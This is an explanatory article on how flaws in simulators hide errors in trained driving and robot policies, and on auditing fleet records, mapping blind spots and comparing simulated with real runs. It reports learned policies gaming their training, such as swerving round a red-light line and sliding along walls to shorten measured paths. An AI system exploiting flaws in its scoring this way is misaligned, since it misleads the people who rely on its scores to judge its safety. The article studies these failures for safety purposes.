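# Can reviewing their records catch the errors of simulation-trained cars and robots earlier?

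## Why errors of machines trained in simulation can stay hidden until use

Driverless cars, walking robots and robot arms often learn their skills in a simulator, a program that imitates the world closely enough for a machine to practise or be tested in it. Practice there is cheap and injures nobody, and one computer can run thousands of copies at once. The result is a policy, the learned rule by which a machine chooses its next action from what it senses. When engineers load the policy into a real car or robot, it meets a world that differs from the simulator in ways nobody listed beforehand. Some of the resulting errors appear on the first day, but others appear only at a particular junction, in a particular kind of weather or in response to a particular human habit, and by then the same policy may be running in thousands of machines. Most of those machines keep some record of what they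 did, so people who review the records might find such errors before the next accident reveals them.

### A car that learned to dodge red lights

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a driving policy trained in simulation at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The researchers hope to put it into a real car in Tartu one day. Their simulator contains a map of the city with 436 km of lanes and represents everything else as boxes and lines. Each practice run places 32 vehicles in a square 200 metres across and lasts 20 to 40 seconds. Ten times a second, the policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby objects and picks a steering angle and an acceleration.

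The program then gives a car points for reaching the next waypoint on its route and deducts points for hitting another vehicle, hitting the road edge or crossing a stop line on a red light. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more points become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and because the same policy drives all the moving vehicles, it is also self-play. One version covered the equivalent of 57 years of driving in eight to ten days, without any examples from human drivers.

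The researchers next ran the policy in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with its own standard tests, and observed it at traffic lights. The simulator they had trained it in drew a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and the line stopped at the edge of that lane. So the policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through on red, which training had never penalised.

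### Omissions, wrong models and wrong tests

The simulation gap, or sim-to-real gap, is any difference between the simulator and the world that changes how well a policy works. The red-light trick and an earlier fault in the same project both came from something the simulator modelled wrongly. In the earlier fault, cars took sharp bends at speeds no real tyre would allow, until the team put a limit on friction. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn that a policy can do very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies".

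An outright omission from a simulator is harder to notice, because nothing on the screen looks odd. The Tartu simulator gives the driving policy perfect information about the objects around it. Walls never hide pedestrians and sensors never miss them, so the policy has had no reason to slow down beside a parked van. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators also rarely model batteries. A real battery's voltage drops under load, which leaves a robot's motors weaker than they were in simulation. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, add that simulated data usually lacks the noise and rare events of real data, and that this gap carries over to systems trained on it. A situation in which a policy errs because its training environment lacked something is called a blind spot, and researchers have studied blind spots directly in game-playing agents.

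An error can also stay hidden because the test doesn't measure it. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road, behind a stop line, would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, so a test that counted only crashes would have found no fault with the policy. But in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, though it had the right of way. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one scene. The two cars avoided each other because the same policy was driving both. A human driving either car might not yield where the policy would.

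The usual measure of failed transfer can miss this kind of error altogether. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap of a policy $\pi$ as

$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|,$$

where $J$ is the total of points the policy earns on average, with later points counting for less. The same scoring rule sits inside both terms. The Tartu team's rule contained no penalty for driving past a stop sign, because their map stores stop signs and yield signs as one kind of line and they treated all of them as yield signs. A policy that ignored every stop sign, in the simulator and on the street alike, would lose no points in either place, and its performance gap on that account would be zero.

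More practice in the same simulator cures none of this. Practice makes a policy better at earning points in the world it has, so where going round the red line is free, further training has no reason to remove the habit and some reason to perfect it. Another fifty years of simulated driving will not put a pedestrian behind a wall in a program without hidden pedestrians. And running an ill-chosen test a million times gives a very precise answer to the wrong question. Sisask and colleagues do name longer training and larger models as one way to improve their policy in general, but for the red lights they propose to change the scoring, with an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red. (A flawed simulator doesn't guarantee the flaw in the policy, either. Gigaflow, the earlier system they were trying to reproduce, committed very few red-light violations, though as far as they can tell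 it modelled the lights in much the same way. Nobody could have read the error off the design.)

Simulated practice works well on errors that somebody has already found. *World Engine* (2026) describes a method tried on Huawei's production driving system. A base policy first learns from more than 80,000 hours of recorded driving. Software then searches the recordings for scenes where that policy's planned path would hit something or leave the road, rebuilds those scenes as realistic simulations, varies the traffic, and trains the policy in them. In 643 simulated tests in which another car cuts in, collisions fell by 45.5%.

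The method's stated limits, however, are much the same as before. It cannot discover a type of danger that no car has recorded. Its images deteriorate when the simulated car strays far from the recorded path, and people still write the scoring rules by hand. Repeating the whole cycle of search and practice also tended to destabilise the smaller model the researchers tried it on.

Collecting more recordings helps with omissions only up to a point. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the car-safety engineer Philip Koopman observes that a million lottery tickets will probably not include a grand prize, so anyone who learned about lotteries from those tickets would conclude that there isn't one. Severe crashes are similarly rare. There are also many different rare situations, and their combined risk is too large to ignore even if each is very unlikely.

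### How companies mix road and simulator

Commercial driverless cars learn from real driving as well as simulation. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the most about its method. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the driving software practises in a simulator by reinforcement learning. In the outer loop, a program called the Critic reviews recordings of real driverless trips and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training material, and the changed software is tested in simulation and reviewed for safety before release.

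According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel by August 2026, while the Critic also examines tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo can simulate situations its fleet has never met, among them a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac (Waymo, 2026). This partly addresses the problem of events nobody recorded, but someone still has to think of each situation, and the simulated elephant has to behave like a real one. Waymo itself writes that no amount of simulation replaces driverless miles, and that simulations may "unconsciously smooth over" novel situations.

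Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's "World Simulator" is here* (2025) reports that Tesla uses a learned simulator to recreate dangerous scenes and to test its software on rare ones. Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, puts the realism of its simulator at 99.7%, a score for how closely the vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), other companies share no similar measurement. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, calls it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build such a simulator and to validate it. Waymo replied by pointing to its safety record, with a tenth as many serious crashes as human drivers over 127 million miles. Cummings and Waymo can both be right, because a low overall crash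 rate doesn't rule out a specific error that nobody has noticed yet.

Cummings's worry about circularity also applies to the Critic, which Waymo wants as an independent judge because without a good one the driving software risks "grading its own homework". The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model, so if that model misreads a scene, the driving software and the Critic could misread it in the same way. Neither of Waymo's two posts gives a figure for how often this happens.

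Outsiders almost never learn where a given fault came from. When a car has learned from both recordings and simulated practice, a bad habit could come from either, or from the scoring, the map or some later layer of software, and nobody can tell which from a video of the error. In a case where retraining failed to fix a fault, Koopman suspects the use of a single network that runs from sensors to driving decisions, but he labels this speculation. So the fact that a car practised in a simulator is not, by itself, evidence that the simulator caused its latest mistake.

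### The steps of a retrospective audit

A retrospective audit systematically reviews records from machines already in use to find errors and their causes. Someone has to record what the machines did, select the parts of the records worth reviewing, judge whether each part shows an error, find the cause, fix it, and check that the fix worked.

The Tartu researchers did most of this on a small scale, with simulated runs. CARLA's automatic scoring picked out violations, and the team then watched 110 at red lights and 117 at stop signs. About 84% of the red-light violations came from a difference in definitions. The car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which its training rules allowed, but CARLA counts a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction. Only the remaining 16% were the trick with the oncoming lane. In 62% of the stop-sign violations, there was nobody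 the car needed to yield to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a danger. The raw totals would not have shown these differences. People had to watch patiently and judge the violations themselves, which is one reason why audits of large fleets are hard.

A convincing check of a repair needs enough exposure, meaning miles, hours or encounters during which the error could have occurred. The Huawei trial of *World Engine* included about 200 km on real roads around Shanghai, during which the old policy needed one safety intervention and the new one needed none. That difference could easily be due to chance.

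Before release, testers can only put a machine through situations that they or their software have come up with, whereas an audit starts from what happened, whether or not anyone had imagined it. Monitoring a machine while it runs also differs from an audit. Waymo's cars, for example, carry a separate layer of software that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Blocking a path may prevent an imminent crash, but it does not explain why the driving software proposed that path or show whether the rest of the fleet will propose it tomorrow.

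Field monitoring, an operator's continuing review of what its own fleet does on the road, is the closest practice to an audit. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls for such monitoring to give an early indication when a system departs from the behaviour expected of one that passed its approval tests. This should catch a software update that makes the system perform worse, but it may do little to catch an error that was present from the start and that the approval tests did not cover.

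### Five dates and one delay

Five dates are enough to describe an error's history. The red-light trick illustrates these dates and shows that a history can stop partway through.

| Date | What happens | The red-light trick |
|---|---|---|
| Error introduced | The fault enters the design or the policy | The team draws each light as a line across one lane and trains on it |
| First recorded | A stored record shows the error for the first time | A saved test run in CARLA |
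| Recognised | A person identifies it as an error | The team watches the 110 violations |
| Repaired | A corrected version replaces the faulty one | Not yet; the team has proposed an extra penalty |
| Repair shown to hold | Enough exposure passes without a recurrence | Not yet |

Detection delay is the time between when an error first appears in the records and when someone recognizes it as an error. It is measured from the first record because reviewing records can't reveal an error before then. Faster or more careful reading of the records could shorten this delay, but shortening the time before the first record would take better tests or better recording.

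Errors can stay hidden because the system under review often determines what gets recorded. Storing everything is expensive, so operators tend to keep only the moments that set off a trigger, which is frequently the machine's own reaction. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a simplified form of the architecture behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3. Radar, camera and lidar (a laser scanner) each track the objects ahead, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three call for it. The paper also mentions that radar and lidar software can both fail to tell a stationary object from its background. Suppose an operator saved a recording each time this system braked. If radar and lidar both missed an object, only the camera would call for braking, so the car would not stop and no recording would be saved. Reviewers would still see plenty of cases in which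 the system had worked.

Records of a car's calls to a remote human can also miss errors, because the car calls only when it is unsure. Machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in exactly the situations for which they lack training, as Koopman notes, so the worst errors may come without a call for help. Gaps in the records can also make the detection delay look shorter than it was. A company that saves recordings only after crashes could honestly report a delay of one day for an error that its cars had been making for a year.

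## Game-playing agents whose simulator left out a hazard

Even when a fleet has stored every second of its driving, the hardest part of an audit is judging from the recordings whether the policy is wrong in a whole kind of situation, because most of the clips show nothing amiss. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) treated this as a statistical problem. The team, from MIT and Microsoft Research, had an agent practise on versions of two small video games that left out a hazard, then play versions that included it. They measured how well different kinds of review could find the problem.

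Their motivating example is a car that has learned to drive in a simulator without ambulances or fire engines. It turns, stops and keeps its distance well. When an ambulance approaches on a real street, the car drives on, because the features it learned to use don't distinguish an ambulance from any other big white vehicle, such as a van. It should pull over and stop for the ambulance but carry on at the speed limit for the van. A policy that can't tell them apart has to treat them alike, however long it practises. Teaching the car to pull over wouldn't help, since it would then pull over for vans too. So the team left the policy as it was and tried to learn which situations it was likely to get wrong, so that the agent could ask for help in them.

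### One bad label and many good ones

The agent describes the world in states, and each state contains only the features the agent has. Many real situations can therefore share one state. Write $\pi_{\text{sim}}(s_{\text{sim}})$ for the action that the simulator-trained policy takes in state $s_{\text{sim}}$, and let a judge's verdict $A$ be 0 if an action is acceptable and 1 if it isn't. The state is a blind spot if

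$$\exists\, s_{\text{real}} \ \text{such that}\ A\big(s_{\text{real}}, \pi_{\text{sim}}(s_{\text{sim}})\big) = 1,$$

where $s_{\text{real}}$ stands for any of the real situations that look like $s_{\text{sim}}$ to the agent. One real situation in which the usual action is unacceptable is enough.

This makes an unacceptable label stronger evidence than an acceptable one. The agent files labels for ambulances and white vans under the same state. If a reviewer watches the car ignore an ambulance and correctly marks the action as unacceptable, that one label is enough to show that the action can be wrong in that state. An acceptable label from when the car passes a van shows only that the action is fine around vans, so a hundred more of them would not cancel the unacceptable one.

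Suppose that 10% of the real situations that correspond to one state are dangerous, and that a reviewer checks 20 of them at random. The probability that all 20 look clean and the review misses the blind spot is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Reducing that probability below 5% takes 29 checks of that one state. This calculation assumes that the clips are independent, and the reviewer would learn less from 20 clips recorded on the same quiet Sunday.

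Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this problem state representation noise, and it gives false reassurance. They also describe action mismatch noise, which appears when an expert shows what they would have done but doesn't judge the agent's action. For example, the expert might brake where the agent would have changed lanes. Either action may be fine, so the difference is only weak evidence of an error, and this kind of noise leads to false alarms.

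### From scattered labels to a map

The team combined the conflicting labels with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for combining answers from unreliable labellers that doesn't require the true answer for any state. A majority vote would have marked a blind spot as safe if it had nine good labels for every bad one. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at which states are blind spots. It uses the guess to estimate how common blind spots are, and how often blind spots and safe states each receive good and bad labels. It then uses those estimates to revise the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

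Where the judge rules directly on the agent's own actions, the team could fix one of these numbers in advance, since a safe state should never attract a bad label. Say the algorithm has settled on one state in five being a blind spot, and on blind spots attracting good labels 90% of the time. After $k$ good labels and no bad ones, the probability that a state is a blind spot is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9^{k}}{0.2 \times 0.9^{k} + 0.8},$$

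which comes to 13% after five labels and 3% after twenty. The doubt shrinks but never quite goes away.

The next step extends the map to states that nobody has reviewed. The team trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose votes are combined into a probability. Blind spots are rare in the data, so a program can do well by calling every state safe, an outcome that Ramakrishnan calls "extremely dangerous" in MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*. To prevent this, the team repeated the blind-spot examples until there were as many of them as safe examples. This makes the forest flag too many states, so the team calibrated it by holding back 30% of the labelled data and picking the probability cut-off at which it flagged about as many states as the labels had led them to expect.

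### Fruit and pipes

In the first game, Catcher, the agent slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen beneath falling fruit. In the practice version, it earns more points the closer the paddle is to the fruit. The version that stands in for the real world works the same way on the left half of the screen, but some of the fruit on the right half is bad. The agent earns more by moving the paddle away from bad fruit, and loses 100 points if the paddle is directly underneath it. The agent's input includes the positions of the paddle and the fruit, but not whether the fruit is bad.

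The second game is a version of FlappyBird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The simulator rewards flying high and swooping down into the gap. In the "real" version, some pipes are copper, but the agent can't see which ones. Copper pipes near the ground cause a heavy wind, and the agent loses 100 points if it flies high while approaching one.

The judge was also a program. The team trained another agent on the full "real" game and used it to estimate how many points each mistake would eventually lose. A strict judge accepted only the best action, while a lenient judge rejected only the mistakes that would lose the most points, which in Catcher meant the worst 5%. The judge's labels came from three sources: random states, demonstrations in which the expert played, and corrections, in which the agent played and the judge stopped it at each unacceptable action. For random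 states and demonstrations, the team tried one version in which the judge evaluated the agent's intended action and another in which the agent only recorded where it would have acted differently from the expert.

The F1 scores below are for Catcher. F1 combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the map flags, and a perfect score is 1. States are "seen" if they already had labels and "new" if they did not.

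| Source of the labels | Strict, seen | Strict, new | Lenient, seen | Lenient, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, differences only | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, differences then judged | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, differences only | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

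Random review performs best by a wide margin, but the team concedes that it is also the least realistic. It samples from all the states of the game, including states that neither the expert nor the agent would normally reach. An auditor who draws random minutes from a fleet's archive samples only the places where the fleet went.

Demonstrations and corrections score about the same when the judge is strict. A strict judge pulls the agent back as soon as it departs from the best action, so a corrected game looks much like an expert's. Corrections do far better than demonstrations when the judge is lenient and lets the agent get closer to trouble before stepping in.

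The team also let the agent use its map during play and ask the expert for the right action whenever it reached a flagged state. The FlappyBird results below show the agent's points and the share of moves on which it asked the expert.

| Agent | Strict: points | Strict: asked | Lenient: points | Lenient: asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
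| Map from demonstrations, differences then judged | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Map from demonstrations, differences only | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Map from corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

With the map from corrections and a lenient judge, the agent asked on one move in seven and avoided about 60% of the loss. That is a gain for little supervision, but the agent still performed much worse than the one that always asked.

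The team planted the hazard, so we know when the error arose. The judge labels each action on the spot, so a bad label is both the first record of the error and its recognition, and the detection delay is zero by design. The games can therefore show which records contain an error and how to read them, but not how long recordings sit in a real archive before anyone looks. Nobody repaired the policy, which stayed wrong about copper pipes throughout, and the agent used the map only to decide when to ask for help.

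### Why records of good driving miss the failures

In one result in the FlappyBird table, the agent surprisingly did worse with more accurate labels. When the lenient judge reviewed the demonstrations and ruled on every difference between expert and agent, the agent earned less reward than it did with the raw differences, and apparently less than if it had never asked at all. The team gives no margins of error for these rewards, so it is safer to conclude that the agent did no better than if it had never asked.

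The expert flies low toward a copper pipe. Early in the approach, the agent would climb instead, and the lenient judge rules this acceptable because a little climbing from a low height does no harm. The map therefore marks those states as safe. In play, the agent reaches them, keeps climbing without asking for help, and arrives in the high region near the pipe where the penalties are. The demonstrations contain no labels for that region because no expert ever went there. The unreviewed differences had done better by accident, because their false alarms early in the approach led the agent to ask for help, and the expert then steered it low.

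The same thing happens in Catcher, where an expert moves away from bad fruit, so its records cover states far from the fruit when the agent needs to learn about states close to it. Auditing a driving policy against recordings of careful human drivers has this problem too, because careful drivers don't get into the positions that the policy's mistakes would lead to. More hours of such recordings add more of the same states.

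Telling the demonstrator where to go might help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) includes a user study of three ways for a robot to request demonstrations: with no context, after showing what it would do, or after naming the feature it is unsure about. But a robot can name only features it already has, and the ambulance problem starts with a missing feature.

In a longer follow-up, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) point out that a good overseer steps in before the agent reaches dangerous states, so those states never receive labels. An agent that later starts a game near one has no signal that it should ask for help. When the team let the agent play on in Catcher and only recorded the overseer's verdicts, the resulting map of blind spots was much better, but nobody could responsibly collect data that way with a real car.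 The team instead used the corrected games to estimate how the world moves from one state to the next, and copied each bad label forward onto the states the agent would probably have reached. This did about as well in Catcher as letting the agent play on. It also improved the FlappyBird results, but it marked some safe states as dangerous.

A company that already runs driverless cars has records of errors that no driver corrected, because no one in the car can take over. In that one respect, its records are more informative than those of a test programme with attentive safety drivers, but the company got them by exposing the public to the errors.

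Adding even a modest number of corrections to existing demonstrations also improved results in both games. The team started with 250 labels from demonstrations in Catcher and 1,000 in FlappyBird, then added corrections step by step. An audit that draws on several kinds of record should therefore find more errors than a larger audit of one kind. The same caution against relying on one kind of record applies to software that selects which recordings people see.

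### Whether a hidden hazard leaves a visible trace

Ramakrishnan and colleagues state explicitly that the method assumes blind spots don't occur at random but correlate with something the agent can see. The car may not distinguish ambulances from other vehicles, but ambulances tend to be large and to come in certain colours, so the map can learn to mark large vehicles in those colours as risky.

Both games are built to satisfy this assumption. In one, bad fruit falls only on the right half of the screen, and the agent can observe which half it is looking at. In the other, it can observe how low a pipe is, though not what the pipe is made of. If bad fruit could fall anywhere, the definition would put dangerous states on both halves, and a perfectly accurate map would have the agent asking for help all over the screen. The definition also ignores frequency, so a state is a blind spot whether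 one in ten of the situations it could represent is dangerous or one in a million. On a public road, almost any state could represent some rare situation in which the usual action is wrong. A usable map for cars would have to weigh how often the action fails and how badly, and the 2020 paper suggests comparing the harm of a mistake with the burden of asking for help.

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) explain in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* that if the agent has a noisy feature that picks out 30% of ambulances, the method can learn to hand control to a person for those. By the same reasoning, the car would drive past the other 70% as before.

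In that study the agent could in principle perceive the ambulances but had learned to ignore whatever never mattered in training. It drove on a simulated three-lane highway. The team also made the trees green in the simulator and red in the "real" world, a difference that should not affect driving. A version of the method that used every available feature responded to the red trees and, since they were in every scene, always gave the human control. The full method first identified which features the human's driving depended on. People react to ambulances and not to the colour of trees, so this version ignored the trees. This matters for audits because a search for anything in the recordings that differs from the simulator will return many differences that are irrelevant to driving.

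The 2019 study also dropped the assumption that the human helper is perfect. Its simulated human drove badly around trucks, and its agent drove badly around ambulances. The method learned a map of blind spots for each and gave control to whichever was less likely to be in one. Its hand-offs were close to the best possible in both of the study's test domains. But it doesn't handle situations where both have a blind spot, such as when a truck and an ambulance are on the same stretch of highway, which is not unusual.

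### Fallible judges and physical robots

None of the three studies used a physical robot or human reviewers. Each "real world" was a second simulation that differed from the first in ways the researchers had chosen. Those differences are much simpler than the ones between a simulator and a street. Testing that larger gap requires running the same task in simulation and in the physical world, as other researchers have done with indoor robots.

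The 2020 paper did test experts who play acceptably but not perfectly. In Catcher, with 50,000 labels, the Dawid-Skene step classified 48% of states correctly when the demonstrations came from a perfect expert. This rose to 93% when the expert picked any acceptable action at random, because the more varied play separated safe states from blind spots more clearly. Yet the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were, so the agent asked for help on 15% of moves instead of 29%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write in their abstract that dropping the assumptions of a perfect expert and a perfectly trained policy helped their models perform better. That is true of classification, but with both assumptions dropped, the reward was 17.7, well under half of the original 44.9. An auditor who grades a review process only by how many clips it classifies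 correctly could miss a similar drop in performance.

Real people are less reliable than either kind of simulated expert. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote robot operation supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned. They tended to step in when progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A correction that is no improvement doesn't prove that the robot was doing fine, since both actions may have been poor. But it does undermine the rule that one bad label is enough to call a state unsafe, so a single bad label from a human reviewer is a reason to check the state again. If reviewers wrongly object to a safe action 5% of the time, a safe state has a 64% chance of receiving at least one objection in 20 reviews.

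The closest work to a blind-spot map on a physical robot addresses a related problem. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) had simulated agents learn which actions cause damage that their scoring rules fail to penalise, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. They too trained a random forest on corrections, demonstrations and approvals, and the types of feedback ranked in the same order. Corrections prevented damage with less feedback, while differences from demonstrations were less effective. A longer version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), adds a study with 30 participants and a real robot arm that has to carry a block to a bin without hitting a cardboard box or a glass bowl. They report that choosing where to ask for feedback, and in what form, also sped up learning on the arm. However,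 the robot's errors came from an incomplete scoring rule, and the study assumes that human feedback is immediate and accurate.

Studies of robots with a real simulation gap have mostly used corrections to change the policy instead of mapping its errors. *GeCo-SRT* (2026) collects human corrections while a simulator-trained policy runs on a real robot and uses them to train an added perception module. In *Recova* (2026), a real robot works alone until it fails, then a learned recovery policy or a person steps in, and the episode becomes training data. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) tests a learned rule for alerting novice users when a physical robot needs help. In a simulated comparison, the researchers replayed 40 robot states with and without human help to check whether asking was worth the interruption. In the game experiments, asking was worthwhile by design because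 the helper was an expert.

*ReDex* (Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to repairing a blind spot of the 2018 kind. A five-fingered robot hand learned in simulation to flip objects and turn screwdrivers, using only the positions of its own joints. On the real hand, fingers let go too early or pressed too hard, and the policy could not detect this because it had no sense of touch. An operator guided the failing fingers by hand while the policy controlled the others, and the system recorded the motion and the force at each fingertip. The team then trained a new policy on those records, with fingertip force as an additional input. After a few minutes of correction per object, success at flipping rose from 14% to 86%, and average progress in turning a screwdriver rose from 26.0% to 95.3%. The new input matters for the argument about ambulances because it gave the new policy a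 feature that the old one lacked. The errors were easy to find here because the operator was standing next to the hand and could see them happen.

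## Indoor robots that learned to slide along simulated walls

Researchers can't stand beside every robot, as the operator of the five-fingered hand did, but they can run a policy through the same task on one real robot and in the simulator, then compare the two records. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did this with a small wheeled robot in *Sim2Real Predictivity* and found that policies had learned shortcuts that exist only in the simulator. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use the same kind of comparison but do more with it.

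### One route in a room and in its copy

The robot starts in a place it has never seen. It receives camera images and the distance and direction to a goal. At each step it turns left or right by 30 degrees, moves forward 25 cm, or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal, and fails if it takes more than 200 steps or collides too often.

In 2019 research teams competed at this task in the AI Habitat Challenge, held entirely in a simulator called Habitat. Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy that beat another in Habitat would also beat it on a real robot. They arranged tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory, in three layouts of increasing difficulty. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the scans into Habitat.

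The experiment tested nine policies, each trained for 500 million steps in scans of other buildings. They differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used during training. Each policy drove the real robot between five waypoints, three times in each arrangement, and drove a simulated robot of the same size along the same routes in the virtual copy. There were 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and a person had to watch all of them.

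The team scored each policy on its success rate and on its path efficiency. For path efficiency, a failed run scores zero, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest route divided by the distance the robot covered. If policy $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, and $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ are the averages over all the policies, then the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient is

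$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}.$$

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. A value near 1 means that policies with better simulated scores also do better on the robot, and a value near 0 means that the simulated scores don't predict performance on the robot.

The coefficient for success rates under the challenge's settings was 0.18. All but one of the policies reached the goal almost every time in simulation, but their success rates in the real room varied widely.

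### Shortcuts through the wall

The team could tell from the low number that something was wrong, but they had to look at how the simulated robots moved to find the cause. When a robot drove into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the wall and keep going. Many simulators and game engines do this by default because it makes the controls feel smooth to a human player. The real robot has a bump sensor and stops on contact.

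Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from where it began to where it ended. When a robot slid round a corner, its measured path therefore cut straight through the wall, and some routes were measured as shorter than the shortest possible route. The training rewarded efficient paths, so the policies learned to slide.

Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and ran the same nine policies through the copy again. They also tried eleven levels of simulated noise in the robot's movements. The copy matched reality best with sliding off and no noise. The challenge had also used no noise, so sliding accounts for the whole difference between the two columns.

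| Agreement between simulation and robot | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies ranked the wrong way round, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Each correlation is imprecise because it rests on only nine points. By the usual formula, the 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success figure and from about 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. The team also chose the best of 22 settings using the same robot runs it then used to report its results, which tends to exaggerate the improvement. Still, the case against sliding doesn't depend on the correlation alone, since anyone can watch a simulated robot slide along a wall. Scores also fell in scans of other buildings when sliding was turned off, from 0.66 to 0.35 for one policy.

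The noise result pointed to a second fault in the simulator. The noise model came from measurements of this type of robot, so adding it should have made the simulator more realistic. Instead, it made the match worse, and the team suspects that the model doesn't reflect how their robot moved.

The researchers write that policies which rely on sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their own averages show a milder effect. The three policies trained with sliding on had path efficiencies of 0.58, 0.61 and 0.64 on the robot, in the middle of the nine policies. One of them did better than both of the policies that used the same camera input and had trained without sliding, though those two had also trained with movement noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. The flaw did the most damage to the simulator test. One policy scored 0.80 in the flawed simulator and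 0.58 in the room, and a team that saw only the first number would have had no reason to doubt it.

### An audit of the simulator

Kadian and colleagues used a robot's real runs to compare versions of the simulator, rather than to find what the robot did wrong, as in a fleet audit. They kept the policies and the runs fixed, changed the simulator, and checked which version best predicted the runs. Once they had the real runs, they could test another version in less than a minute.

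This kind of audit can find an error before wide release because it needs one robot, one room and about a working week, and the policies don't have to be in use anywhere. No one has to think of sliding beforehand, because each simulated run can be checked against what the real robot did. A single correction to a simulator helps everyone who trains or tests in it afterwards.

Nobody seems to have recorded when a learned policy first exploited sliding in a saved run, so the detection delay is uncertain. The challenge and the paper both date from 2019, which makes the delay less than a year if counted from the challenge. It could be several years if counted from the first slide in any simulator, because sliding was part of the simulators' design, and DeepMind Lab, which has the same behaviour, dates from 2016. The fix spread to later work. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer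 of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) turned sliding off because of this finding, so that its agents could not "cheat" in the same way.

### From ranking policies to predicting success

The corrected simulator, without sliding, ranked the nine policies far better, but its scores were too low on average. Mean path efficiency was 0.57 on the robot, 0.67 in the simulator with sliding and 0.52 without it. The high correlation can't be used to detect this error, because adding the same amount to every simulated score leaves the correlation unchanged.

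The same thing happens with today's robot arms. Many run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilds real workspaces in simulation and tests the same policies in both. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case, but the policies still compared the same way. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) also found that simulated success rose and fell with real success during training, even where the two rates differed. A developer can therefore use these simulations to choose the better of two policies, but not to decide whether a policy is good enough to release, because that decision depends on the success rate itself.

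Some simulators now also come close to predicting the real success rate. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.9686 between simulated and real results, with an average error of about 4 points, over 22 combinations of robot and task. Part of that agreement probably comes from the mix of tasks, since a hard task tends to be hard both in simulation and in reality. Those policies had also trained on recordings from real robots, so they had no chance to learn a trick like sliding.

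### The correction formula

A few real runs can turn a biased simulated score into a usable estimate. Let $Y$ be the result of a real run, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $f$ be the result of a simulated run of the same situation. Since $Y = f + (Y - f)$ in every situation, the same holds for the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y-f].$$

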